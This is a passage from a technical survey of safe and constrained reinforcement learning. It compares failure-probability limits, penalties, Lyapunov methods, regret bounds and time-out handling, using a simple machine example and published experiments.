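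So the choice depends on what the modeller knows. An owner who knows what a broken machine costs should use that cost as the penalty. If the requirement is a permitted failure rate, as a regulator might set, a penalty enforces it only indirectly and, as in the machine example, may fail to meet it.

### Risk as a criterion of its own

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue for a limit on risk in reinforcement learning. They define a policy's risk as the probability of entering an "error state", a state that the controller should not enter. They write this risk as an undiscounted expected total, like the machine's failure cost, and note that discounting would understate it. Because the definition doesn't involve the reward, the modeller doesn't have to express failure as a very large negative reward, a practice they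 argue against.

An earlier paper by Geibel, *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, combined a discounted reward with an undiscounted limit on risk. As in the machine example, a stationary policy may not be enough for that combination.

Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm works on a weighted combination of value and risk, and adjusts the weight until the policy is within the risk limit and performs well. It searches only for deterministic policies, so the best stationary policy it could find for the machine is "always careful". They applied it to a feed tank with random inflows upstream of a distillation column, a task that others had solved as a control problem with limits on the probability of violations. Their algorithm also worked without some of the assumptions that the earlier solution needed. It is a heuristic, and they left questions about its convergence open.

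*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raises the practical objection that an algorithm must visit error states repeatedly to learn the risk from experience, and these states may be car collisions or helicopter crashes. The objection does not apply to the definition of risk, which works equally well when the transition probabilities are known.

### Dead ends in the linear program

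With known probabilities, the linear program over expected visits can handle dead ends exactly. In i-dual, Trevizan and colleagues add an unknown for each state x, written here as ρ_D(x), for the flow that leaves the model through an artificial dead-end exit. The flow equation becomes

Σ ρ(x,a) + ρ_D(x) = η(x) + Σ q(y→x) flows from other states,

where the last term stands for expected arrivals, as before. A further equation requires the flow into the goal and the flow through the exits to add up to 1. Without the exits, flow that entered a dead end would have nowhere to go, and the program would have no solution.

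The sum of all ρ_D(x) is the probability that a run ends in a dead end. The program multiplies this sum by a penalty d_0 in the objective and by a penalty d_j in the limit on each secondary cost. As with Kolobov's finite penalty, the controller may use the exit in any state where continuing would cost more than the penalty, so the sum can include runs that could still have succeeded.

The penalties in the limits have a consequence that is easy to overlook. Since the other costs are non-negative, a limit of d̂_j on secondary cost j implies

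probability of a dead end ≤ d̂_j/d_j.

Trevizan and colleagues set every dead-end penalty to 1,000. Their first exploding-blocks problem allows at most 0.10 expected explosions, and a dead end counts as 1,000 explosions, so the probability of reaching one can be at most 0.0001. This implicit limit does no harm in that version of the problem because dead ends are avoidable. Where some risk of a dead end is unavoidable, the limit could make a feasible task look impossible.

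They also describe a version without penalties, which solves two programs. The first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, subject to the original limits. The second minimises the primary cost while keeping the probability of success at that maximum. For the machine, the first program gives a probability of 0.96 and the second gives the policy "always careful". If the modeller instead requires a success probability of at least 0.90 in the second program, the solution is the mixture with 2.875 steps.

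### A limit on never reaching the goal

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that criteria that put success first can be too conservative, and instead limits the probability of never reaching the goal to a chosen ε. When the controller can wait, this is stricter than limiting the probability of failure. In the machine with "fast" and "wait", the controller can keep the probability of failure at 0.10 by waiting forever in half of the episodes, but no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.8, so Otsubo's problem has no solution for ε = 0.10.

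Otsubo considers two objectives. One is the expected cost over successful runs only. The other counts the cost of every run up to the point where it can no longer succeed.

The probability of never reaching the goal is the long-run fraction of time spent away from it, which is awkward to combine with a total cost, so Otsubo replaces it with a discounted fraction. If T is now the number of steps to the goal, with γ^T counted as 0 if the run never reaches it, the discounted fraction is 1 − E[γ^T]. This is never smaller than the true probability, because a run that succeeds late also counts as a partial failure. A policy that keeps the discounted fraction within a limit therefore keeps the true probability within it too. Discounting the penalty for failure had the opposite effect, because it counted late failures as only partial ones.

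This safety margin makes slow tasks look risky. With γ = 0.999, the estimate for "always careful" is 0.044, close to the true 0.04. But a task that always succeeds after 1,000 steps gets an estimate of 0.63, which exceeds any reasonable limit.

To find the best policy, Otsubo turns the limit into a game. Take the objective that counts every run. Let C be a policy's expected cost, L its discounted fraction and c a target cost. The larger of C and (c/ε)·L is at most c exactly when C ≤ c and L ≤ ε. The smallest c that some policy can achieve is therefore the optimal cost. An imagined opponent picks a weight α between 0 and 1, and the controller minimises

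α·C + (1 − α)·(c/ε)·L.

This is the Lagrangian method in another form, with multiplier λ = (1 − α)c/(αε). For the machine with ε = 0.10 and c = 2.875, the opponent's best weight α is about 0.605 as γ approaches 1, which again gives λ = 18.75.

The discount applies to L but not to C, so the penalty for failure is multiplied by γ at every step. Otsubo interprets the weight as a belief about which of two models is true. Only the model for the limit can end at random, so each step survived makes the other model more likely. The optimal policy mixes two deterministic policies, which generally depend on the step number. They are computed for weights just below and just above the opponent's best weight.

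Part of this effort seems avoidable. In a finite model with strictly positive costs, the linear program with dead-end exits should exactly solve the undiscounted version that counts the cost of every run, if it allows exits only in states from which the controller can avoid the goal forever. The version that counts only the cost of successful runs is harder because whether a run's cost counts is known only at its end. The state therefore has to include the cost so far.

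Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed around two obstacles inside a walled square. Steering errors of up to 15 degrees can make it collide, which ends the run in failure. The limit ε was 0.05 and γ was 0.999. Each policy was run for 100,000 simulated episodes, with the same cost per step after any collision.

| Policy | Expected cost of successful runs | Collisions |
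|---|---|---|
| Highest success probability, then cost of successful runs | 19.34 | 9 |
| Highest success probability, then cost of all runs | 19.32 | 12 |
| Limit of 0.05, cost of successful runs | 16.10 | 3,014 |
| Limit of 0.05, cost of all runs | 16.11 | 3,014 |

The cautious policies usually detoured to the right of the first obstacle. With the limit, the robot more often took the riskier route to the left, which cut the cost by about 17%.

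The agent collided in 3% of episodes, although the limit allowed 5%. The discount probably accounts for most of the gap. If each step has a cost of 1, a successful run of 16 steps adds about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate.

The experiment supports the claim that the method stays within its limit, at least in one small simulated task. Compared with the cautious policy, the robot saved about 3.2 units of cost per successful run but collided more than 300 times as often, or one extra collision for every 108 units saved. An owner who considers a collision worse than 108 units of cost would prefer the cautious policy. A limit permits every failure up to ε, even if each one saves very little, so the modeller should check how much cost each extra failure saves before accepting the policy.

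When Otsubo raised the per-step cost after hitting the wall from 1 to 100, the policy optimized over all runs stopped hitting the wall. The policy optimized over only successful runs still hit it 264 times, because its objective excluded the cost of failed runs.

### The incentive to end early

Failure ends the episode, so it also stops all other per-step costs from accruing. Suppose the machine does 1 unit of damage to its surroundings on each step, and its only safety limit is an expected total damage of at most 2. "Always fast" meets this limit with an expected damage of 1, while "always careful" exceeds it with 4, even though "always fast" fails five times as often. An action that wrecked the machine on the first step would meet the limit equally well.

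If the controller maximises the probability of success within this budget, it mixes in enough fast work to bring the damage down to 2, and fails with probability 0.147. The task is feasible under the damage budget alone, but adding a failure limit of 0.10 makes it infeasible, because the least damage achievable within that limit is 2.875.

A budget on accumulated cost needs a separate limit on failure, because adding a charge for failure to the damage total, as the penalties d_j in i-dual do, is not a reliable substitute. With a charge of 4, failing adds as much damage as "always careful" would still accumulate, so wrecking the machine no longer lowers the total. But "always fast" then totals 1.8 and still meets the budget. With a charge of 1,000, "always fast" totals 201 and "always careful" totals 44, and no policy meets the budget.

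Whether ending an episode punishes or benefits the controller depends on the sign of the rewards it would otherwise accumulate. Geibel and Wysotzki note that if rewards are positive, ending the episode in an error state is an implicit punishment, since the controller loses all later rewards. The size of that punishment depends on how much reward was still to come, so it doesn't hold the risk to any chosen level. The controller is also punished for reaching the goal if that ends the episode too. For example, a machine that receives a reward of 1 per step does better by working carefully than by working fast, and does best if it can wait forever.

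Averaging over successful runs creates a subtler version of the problem, because a controller can improve the average by abandoning slow runs. Suppose a machine that always works carefully could quit permanently if it was still in s after 10 steps. It would then miss the goal with probability 0.094, within a limit of 0.10, and its average over successful runs would fall from 4 steps to about 3.4, even though no step would be faster. Otsubo's approximation for this objective includes such a rule, switching to a policy that makes reaching the goal as unlikely as possible once a run's cost reaches a large bound M. A large M makes the switch rare, but the incentive comes from the objective and remains for any M.

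## What a limit on an average guarantees in one episode and during learning

A limit on an expected total restricts the average over many episodes that start in the same state and follow the same policy. It doesn't limit the total in any single episode, and it doesn't apply to the other policies that a learning program tries before it settles on one.

The machine's "always careful" policy takes 4 steps on average, but it takes more than 20 with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If costs are non-negative and the expected total is d, Markov's inequality says that the total reaches m with probability at most d/m. For more than 20 careful steps, this gives 4/21, or 19%, which is far above the true probability. Other policies attain the bound. For example, a policy that costs nothing in 90% of episodes and 20 in the rest has an average cost of exactly 2, so it attains the bound at m = 20. For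 very long episodes in a transient model, the geometric bound from earlier is much tighter.

A limit on the probability of failure in one episode allows a higher probability of at least one failure over many episodes. If 20 machines work independently and each fails with probability 10%, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To keep that probability at 10%, each machine could fail with probability at most 0.5%, but no policy for the machine gets below 4%. Even under the "always careful" policy, the probability that a machine has failed exceeds 10% by the third job. An owner who wants to limit failure over a series of jobs should model the series as one episode, which ends at the first failure or after the last job.

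A limit of zero is the exception, because non-negative costs that average zero must total zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this to turn a ban on unsafe events into an ordinary constraint with a threshold of 0. Its guarantee covers only the final deployed policy, and the method assumes training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting.

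A hard bound on accumulated cost is usually impossible to guarantee. As Trevizan and colleagues explain, a policy that can revisit a state has a positive probability of running for at least n steps, for every n. If each step costs at least some fixed positive amount, no finite bound holds in every run. The machine can avoid loops by counting its steps and then choosing "fast", which always ends the episode. A drone has no such action if a gust may blow it back to its previous position at any time, so no amount of fuel is certain to be enough.

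### Optimal plans that look wrong halfway

The machine's task has several optimal policies, all with 2.875 expected steps and a failure probability of 0.10. They differ in how the risk changes during an episode. Once the mixed policy draws "always fast", the machine fails with probability 0.20, while the stationary policy keeps the risk at 0.10 on every visit to s.

These differences matter if the controller replans. Suppose it solves the problem again at every visit to s with a limit of 0.10 and carries out only the first step of the new plan.

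| Optimal policy at the start | Risk of failure later in the episode | Overall risk with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, "fast" with probability 0.13 | 0.10 at every visit | 0.10 |
| Mixed, "always fast" with probability 0.375 | 0.20 after drawing "fast", 0.04 after drawing "careful" | 0.15 |
| Careful for three steps, then one biased coin | 0.18 on reaching the fourth step | 0.04 |

With the mixed policy, replanning means a new draw at every visit, so the machine works fast too often and exceeds the limit. With the last policy, every new plan begins with a careful step, so the machine never works fast and takes 4 steps on average.

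The stationary policy avoids both problems here, but in some constrained problems no optimal policy avoids both. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal for the problem that remains. Haviv's model limits how often the process visits states and actions in the long run, and the process can settle in any of several separate parts of the state space.

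The same thing happens with total costs. Suppose a coin toss sends the machine to site A, where it can work fast or carefully as before, or to site B, where the job takes one step and can't fail. The overall limit on the failure probability is 0.10. The only optimal plan is to work fast at A, which fails with probability 0.20 there and so 0.10 overall. But a controller that applied the 0.10 limit again on reaching A would reject this plan.

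Whether this is a fault depends on whom the limit protects. People who work at site A face a 20% risk even though the limit is 10%, and the unused allowance at B doesn't help them. If the owner only counts broken machines, the plan is right and replanning is wasteful. Applying the limit again at A would cut the overall risk to 5% but raise the average time from 1 step to 1.94.

Haviv notes that sample-path constraints, which apply to each run separately, don't have this drawback. They suit long-run frequencies, because costs average out over an endless run. But a single episode either fails or doesn't, so a sample-path limit on failure would forbid failure entirely.

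In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012) preserve a form of the principle by changing the limit at states that the process can reach from the start. In the example, the limit becomes 0.20 at A and 0 at B, and working fast at A is then optimal for the remaining problem too. A fixed penalty for failure needs no such adjustments, because a controller that minimises steps plus penalties ranks the actions at A the same way before and after the coin toss.

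### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

To plan with changing limits, the controller can add the remaining allowance b to the state. In state x it chooses an action a and an allowance b(y) for each possible next state y such that

c₁(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) b(y) ≤ b,

where c₁ is the constrained cost. If it chooses a at random, the inequality has to hold on average over the draw.

The machine starts with an allowance of 0.10. A careful step uses 0.01. Episodes that end need no further allowance, so the remaining 0.09 is divided among the 75% that continue, which raises the allowance to 0.09/0.75 = 0.12. Two more careful steps raise it to 0.147 and then 0.182, which is the risk in the last row of the table. This method requires a larger model. If the controller distinguishes 100 levels of b, it has 100 times as many states, and it has to round allowances down to stay within the limit.

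The controller can instead record the cost incurred so far, which lets the modeller limit the probability that a single run exceeds a budget. Such a limit is called a chance constraint. As with failure, the modeller assigns a cost of 1 to the step where the running total first passes the budget, then solves the usual linear program for the larger model. Suppose the machine may take more than 10 steps in at most 1% of episodes. Of the three optimal policies in the table, only the one with three careful steps and one coin qualifies. It is as fast on average as the other two, so the extra constraint does not increase the average time.

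A tail constraint limits the average cost over the worst episodes, say the worst tenth. For "always careful", these are the episodes that last more than 8 steps, and they take 12 steps on average. The calculation uses the fact that the average of a total cost Z over the worst share α of episodes is the smallest value of

z + E[(Z − z)⁺]/α

over all numbers z. For a fixed z, the excess over z is again a total cost in the larger model, so the controller can solve a linear program for each z and keep the best solution.

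For failure itself, neither kind of constraint adds anything, because the expected failure cost is already a probability.

### From one safe policy to the next

So far the controller has known the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning program has to estimate them, or the costs that follow from them, by trying out policies. A Lagrangian method offers little protection during this learning, because it enforces the limit only once the penalty and the policy have converged.

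Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Their model is transient, with a single terminal state. The method needs a baseline policy that already meets the limit d. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Compute the baseline's expected constrained cost from each state, and its expected number of steps.
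2. Divide the unused part of d by the expected number of steps. This gives an extra charge ε per step.
3. Let L(x) be the baseline's expected total from x of the constrained cost plus ε per step. From the starting state, L equals d.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities π(a|x) with the lowest expected main cost, subject to Σ π(a|x)[c₁(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) L(y)] ≤ L(x).
5. Use the new policy as the baseline and repeat.

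L is a Lyapunov function. By the argument used for the budget μ in transient models, the new policy's expected constrained cost from the start state is at most the value of L at that state, which is d.

For the machine with "always careful" as the baseline, the unused allowance is 0.06, and the baseline takes 4 steps, so ε = 0.015 and L(s) = 0.10. If the new policy works fast with probability p, the inequality becomes

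0.2p + (0.01 + 0.75 × 0.10)(1 − p) ≤ 0.10,

which allows p up to about 0.13. A single update has found the optimal stationary policy.

With the two sites, progress is slower. The baseline now takes 2.5 steps on average and fails with probability 0.02, so ε = 0.032. This gives A an allowance of 0.168, less than the 0.20 that working fast requires, while B gets an allowance it can't use. Further updates raise A's allowance to 0.188 and then gradually towards 0.20. Chow and colleagues also describe a version that maximizes the sum of the extra charges over all states, and they show that it puts the whole charge on the state with the fewest expected visits. In the example that state is B, so A's allowance stays at 0.04, and the policy remains safe but never improves because the machine always works carefully.

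Chow and colleagues prove that each update keeps the policy within the limit and doesn't increase the main cost. They can guarantee an optimal policy only if the baseline is already close enough to one, which they acknowledge is hard to check. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) also notes that choosing extra charges that still allow the optimal policy generally requires knowing that policy.

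In the experiments, an agent crossed a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles. Each move reduced the reward by 1, reaching the destination earned 1,000, and 5% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. The constrained cost was 1 for each step on an obstacle, with a limit of 5, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. With known transition probabilities, the method above met the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most cases but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. Simpler safe methods barely improved on the baseline. One of them spreads the limit evenly over the steps, allowing only 5/200 = 0.025 expected obstacles per step, although a route through four obstacles would meet the real limit.

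Chow and colleagues then replaced the exact values with neural networks that learned from experience, and tested limits of 1 and 5 on the average number of obstacles hit per episode. They started from a randomised policy to make the task harder. Once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe, whereas the Lagrangian versions violated the limit more often. This is encouraging, but it was observed on only one family of grids, and the theorem does not cover it because the theorem requires exact values and a safe start. A safe agent could also still hit an obstacle in most episodes, because the limits applied only to the average. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) later extended the approach to continuous actions.

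A learner can also become safe without learning to reach its goal. In an experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent that had no information about the safety of states soon began moving back and forth between two states. It avoided failure but never reached the goal, much like the machine that waits forever.

### When a trial policy may never end

Regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, is the total cost the learner incurs over K episodes minus K times the lowest expected cost. If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average excess cost per episode tends to zero.

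*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a shortest path problem one bad episode can make the regret infinite. A learner with little data may wrongly estimate that waiting will eventually reach the goal. If it changes its policy only between episodes, it waits forever, because the episode never ends and the policy is never corrected.

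Stopping every episode after H steps and optimising for that horizon can also fail, because for any fixed H the learner may settle on a suboptimal policy, and its regret then grows in proportion to K. Minimising the average cost per step can lead the learner never to finish. In Tarbouriech and colleagues' construction, one free step at the goal leads back to the start. If staying costs 1 per step and finishing costs 3, finishing then averages 1.5 per step and staying averages 1, so the learner would stay forever, at infinite total cost.

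The UC-SSP algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable model consistent with the data. It gives each policy a deadline, chosen so that in this model the policy misses it with probability at most 1/√k in episode k. If the policy misses the deadline, the algorithm ignores costs and tries to reach the goal as quickly as possible, again with deadlines, until the episode ends. When all costs are equal, the regret is at most on the order of D·S·√(A·D·K), up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and D is the shortest expected time to the goal from the worst starting state.

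Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, improved this to B·S·√(A·K), where B bounds the optimal expected cost from any state. They also proved that any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order B·√(S·A·K). Their simpler algorithm replans whenever it is about to take an action it has tried too rarely, even in the middle of an episode. Once it has enough data on every action, its policies reach the goal with high probability. With B = 4, two states and a cost of 1 per step, the formula for how much data is enough requires more than 160,000 trials of each action. The theorem describes how regret grows over a very long time and guarantees little about the first thousand episodes.

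*Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) closed the remaining √S gap for B ≥ 1. According to *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), another group established the same rate at about the same time. Recent work such as *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) still relies on Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's two main conditions, reachability and infinite cost.

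The main results therefore exclude dead ends. Tarbouriech and colleagues give a variant that allows dead ends, but it requires that the agent can return to the start from any state at a known finite cost, which may be impossible for a robot that has fallen down the stairs.

A failure limit also conflicts with the rescue phase of UC-SSP, which does not account for costs. The machine ends the episode quickest by working fast, which has a 20% risk of failure. A safe learner would need a fallback that is certain to finish and safe enough, such as "always careful". That fallback fails with probability 0.04, so a limit of 0.10 leaves 0.06 for everything the learner tries before switching to it.

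### Keeping a limit while learning

Much of the theory of learning under limits fixes the number of steps in an episode so that no episode can run forever, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Results for this setting differ in how they count violations.

If episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it, a learner can appear safe by alternating between risky and overly cautious policies. Over 1,000 episodes, the machine could use "always fast" in 375 and "always careful" in 625. Each fast episode exceeds the limit by 0.10 and each careful one is 0.06 below it, so the total violation is zero. If only the excesses are counted, the total violation is 37.5.

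*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) counts only the excesses over the limit and bounds both regret and violation by a multiple of √K, where K is the number of episodes. The bound in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) grows like K^0.93. After 10,000 episodes, √K is 100 and K^0.93 is about 5,200, although the bounds also depend on constant factors. When the limit is on failure, the total excess bounds the expected number of failures beyond what the limit allows.

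Enforcing a limit strictly can increase regret when there is little room below the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that if a learner's total violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret in some problems is at least on the order of √K/ρ, where ρ is the margin by which a known safe policy stays below the limit. For the machine, "always careful" gives ρ = 0.06. If the limit were 0.05 instead of 0.10, ρ would be 0.01 and this lower bound would be six times as high. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has separate theorems for relaxed and strict feasibility.

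Other methods satisfy the limit in every episode, with high probability. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of safety. Early in learning, the pessimistic estimates may rule out every policy, so the method also needs a policy the user knows is safe.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from a safe policy. Before each episode, its algorithm chooses at random between this policy and a new one, with probabilities that keep the average within the limit. This guarantee has the same weakness as that of the mixed policy above. With "always careful" as the safe policy and a limit of 0.10, a new policy that is certain to fail could run in 1 episode out of 16, because (15/16) × 0.04 + 1/16 = 0.10. The risk of failure is 0.10 before the draw, but either 0.04 or 1 once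 the chosen policy is known.

*RECREG* (2026) is closer to the machine's setting because it treats unsafe states as an absorbing class. It proves that if a safe policy exists, its backup policy converges with probability 1 to a policy that is as safe as possible. It needs a further assumption to extend a safety check from finitely many steps to an unlimited horizon.

### A time-out is not an ending

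Training programs usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one. Chow and colleagues cite such time-outs to justify their assumption that every episode ends. The assumption then holds during training, but a robot trained with a 200-step limit may run for longer when someone uses it.

A learner's cost estimates depend on how it treats the last step before a time-out. Many learning methods use bootstrapping, which estimates the cost from a state as the cost of the next step plus the current estimate for the state that follows. After a true ending, the remaining cost is zero. A time-out interrupts a task that would have continued, so the learner should still add the estimate for the next state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes confusing the two as a common mistake.

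Suppose the machine always works carefully and training stops each episode after 4 steps. If the learner treats the time-out as an ending, it estimates the total time as 2.734 steps and the probability of failure as 0.027, as if the task had a deadline. If it bootstraps at the time-out, its estimates satisfy v = 1 + 0.75v for the time and f = 0.01 + 0.75f for failure. The solutions, v = 4 and f = 0.04, are correct even though no training episode lasts more than 4 steps.

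Bootstrapping helps even when the machine works fast with probability 0.001 and otherwise waits. Few failures occur in 100-step training episodes, but solving f = 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999f gives the true failure probability of 0.2. If the machine always waits and each wait costs 1, the estimated total cost correctly grows without bound.

Bootstrapping can't supply information about states the learner never sees. If a robot's battery becomes unreliable after 1,000 steps and training episodes stop at 500, the learner has no data on that risk. If the task itself ends at a fixed time, the time-out is a true ending.

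The experimental evidence concerns rewards. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward of simulated walking robots by about 10% to 20%, though they could learn without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains, and notes that researchers often don't document whether they bootstrap at time-outs. Failing to do so may be more serious for a safety cost, because underestimating the cost makes a policy look safer than it is.

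Time-outs also affect how strict a limit is. According to *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), many safe learning tasks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. If the task has no natural end, that sum depends on the time-out. A limit of 10 unsafe steps allows 1% of steps to be unsafe in episodes of 1,000 steps, but 2% in episodes of 500.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

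*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one in which an episode ends as soon as the agent violates a constraint, and solves that instead. It claims that the two problems have the same optimal value function and optimal policy.

Early termination can't work for every limit on an average. The machine's failure already ends the episode, so early termination changes nothing, and the fastest policy without constraints is still "always fast", which fails with probability 0.20. Early termination suits a budget that each run has to respect, such as a fuel allowance. The penalty for ending the run must then be large enough to remove the incentive to end early.

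During training, the method guarantees that the accumulated cost in a single episode exceeds the budget by at most the cost of one step. It doesn't limit how many episodes end over budget, so all 10,000 episodes in a training run could. Outside a simulator, someone must also be able to stop the agent safely when it exceeds the budget.

One drawback the paper identifies is that the agent visits fewer states when its episodes end early. To compensate, it adds models that use the context of past experience, and it reports higher final returns and lower costs on several benchmarks. Still, a drone whose training flights always end when it enters a dangerous area gets no practice at flying out of one.
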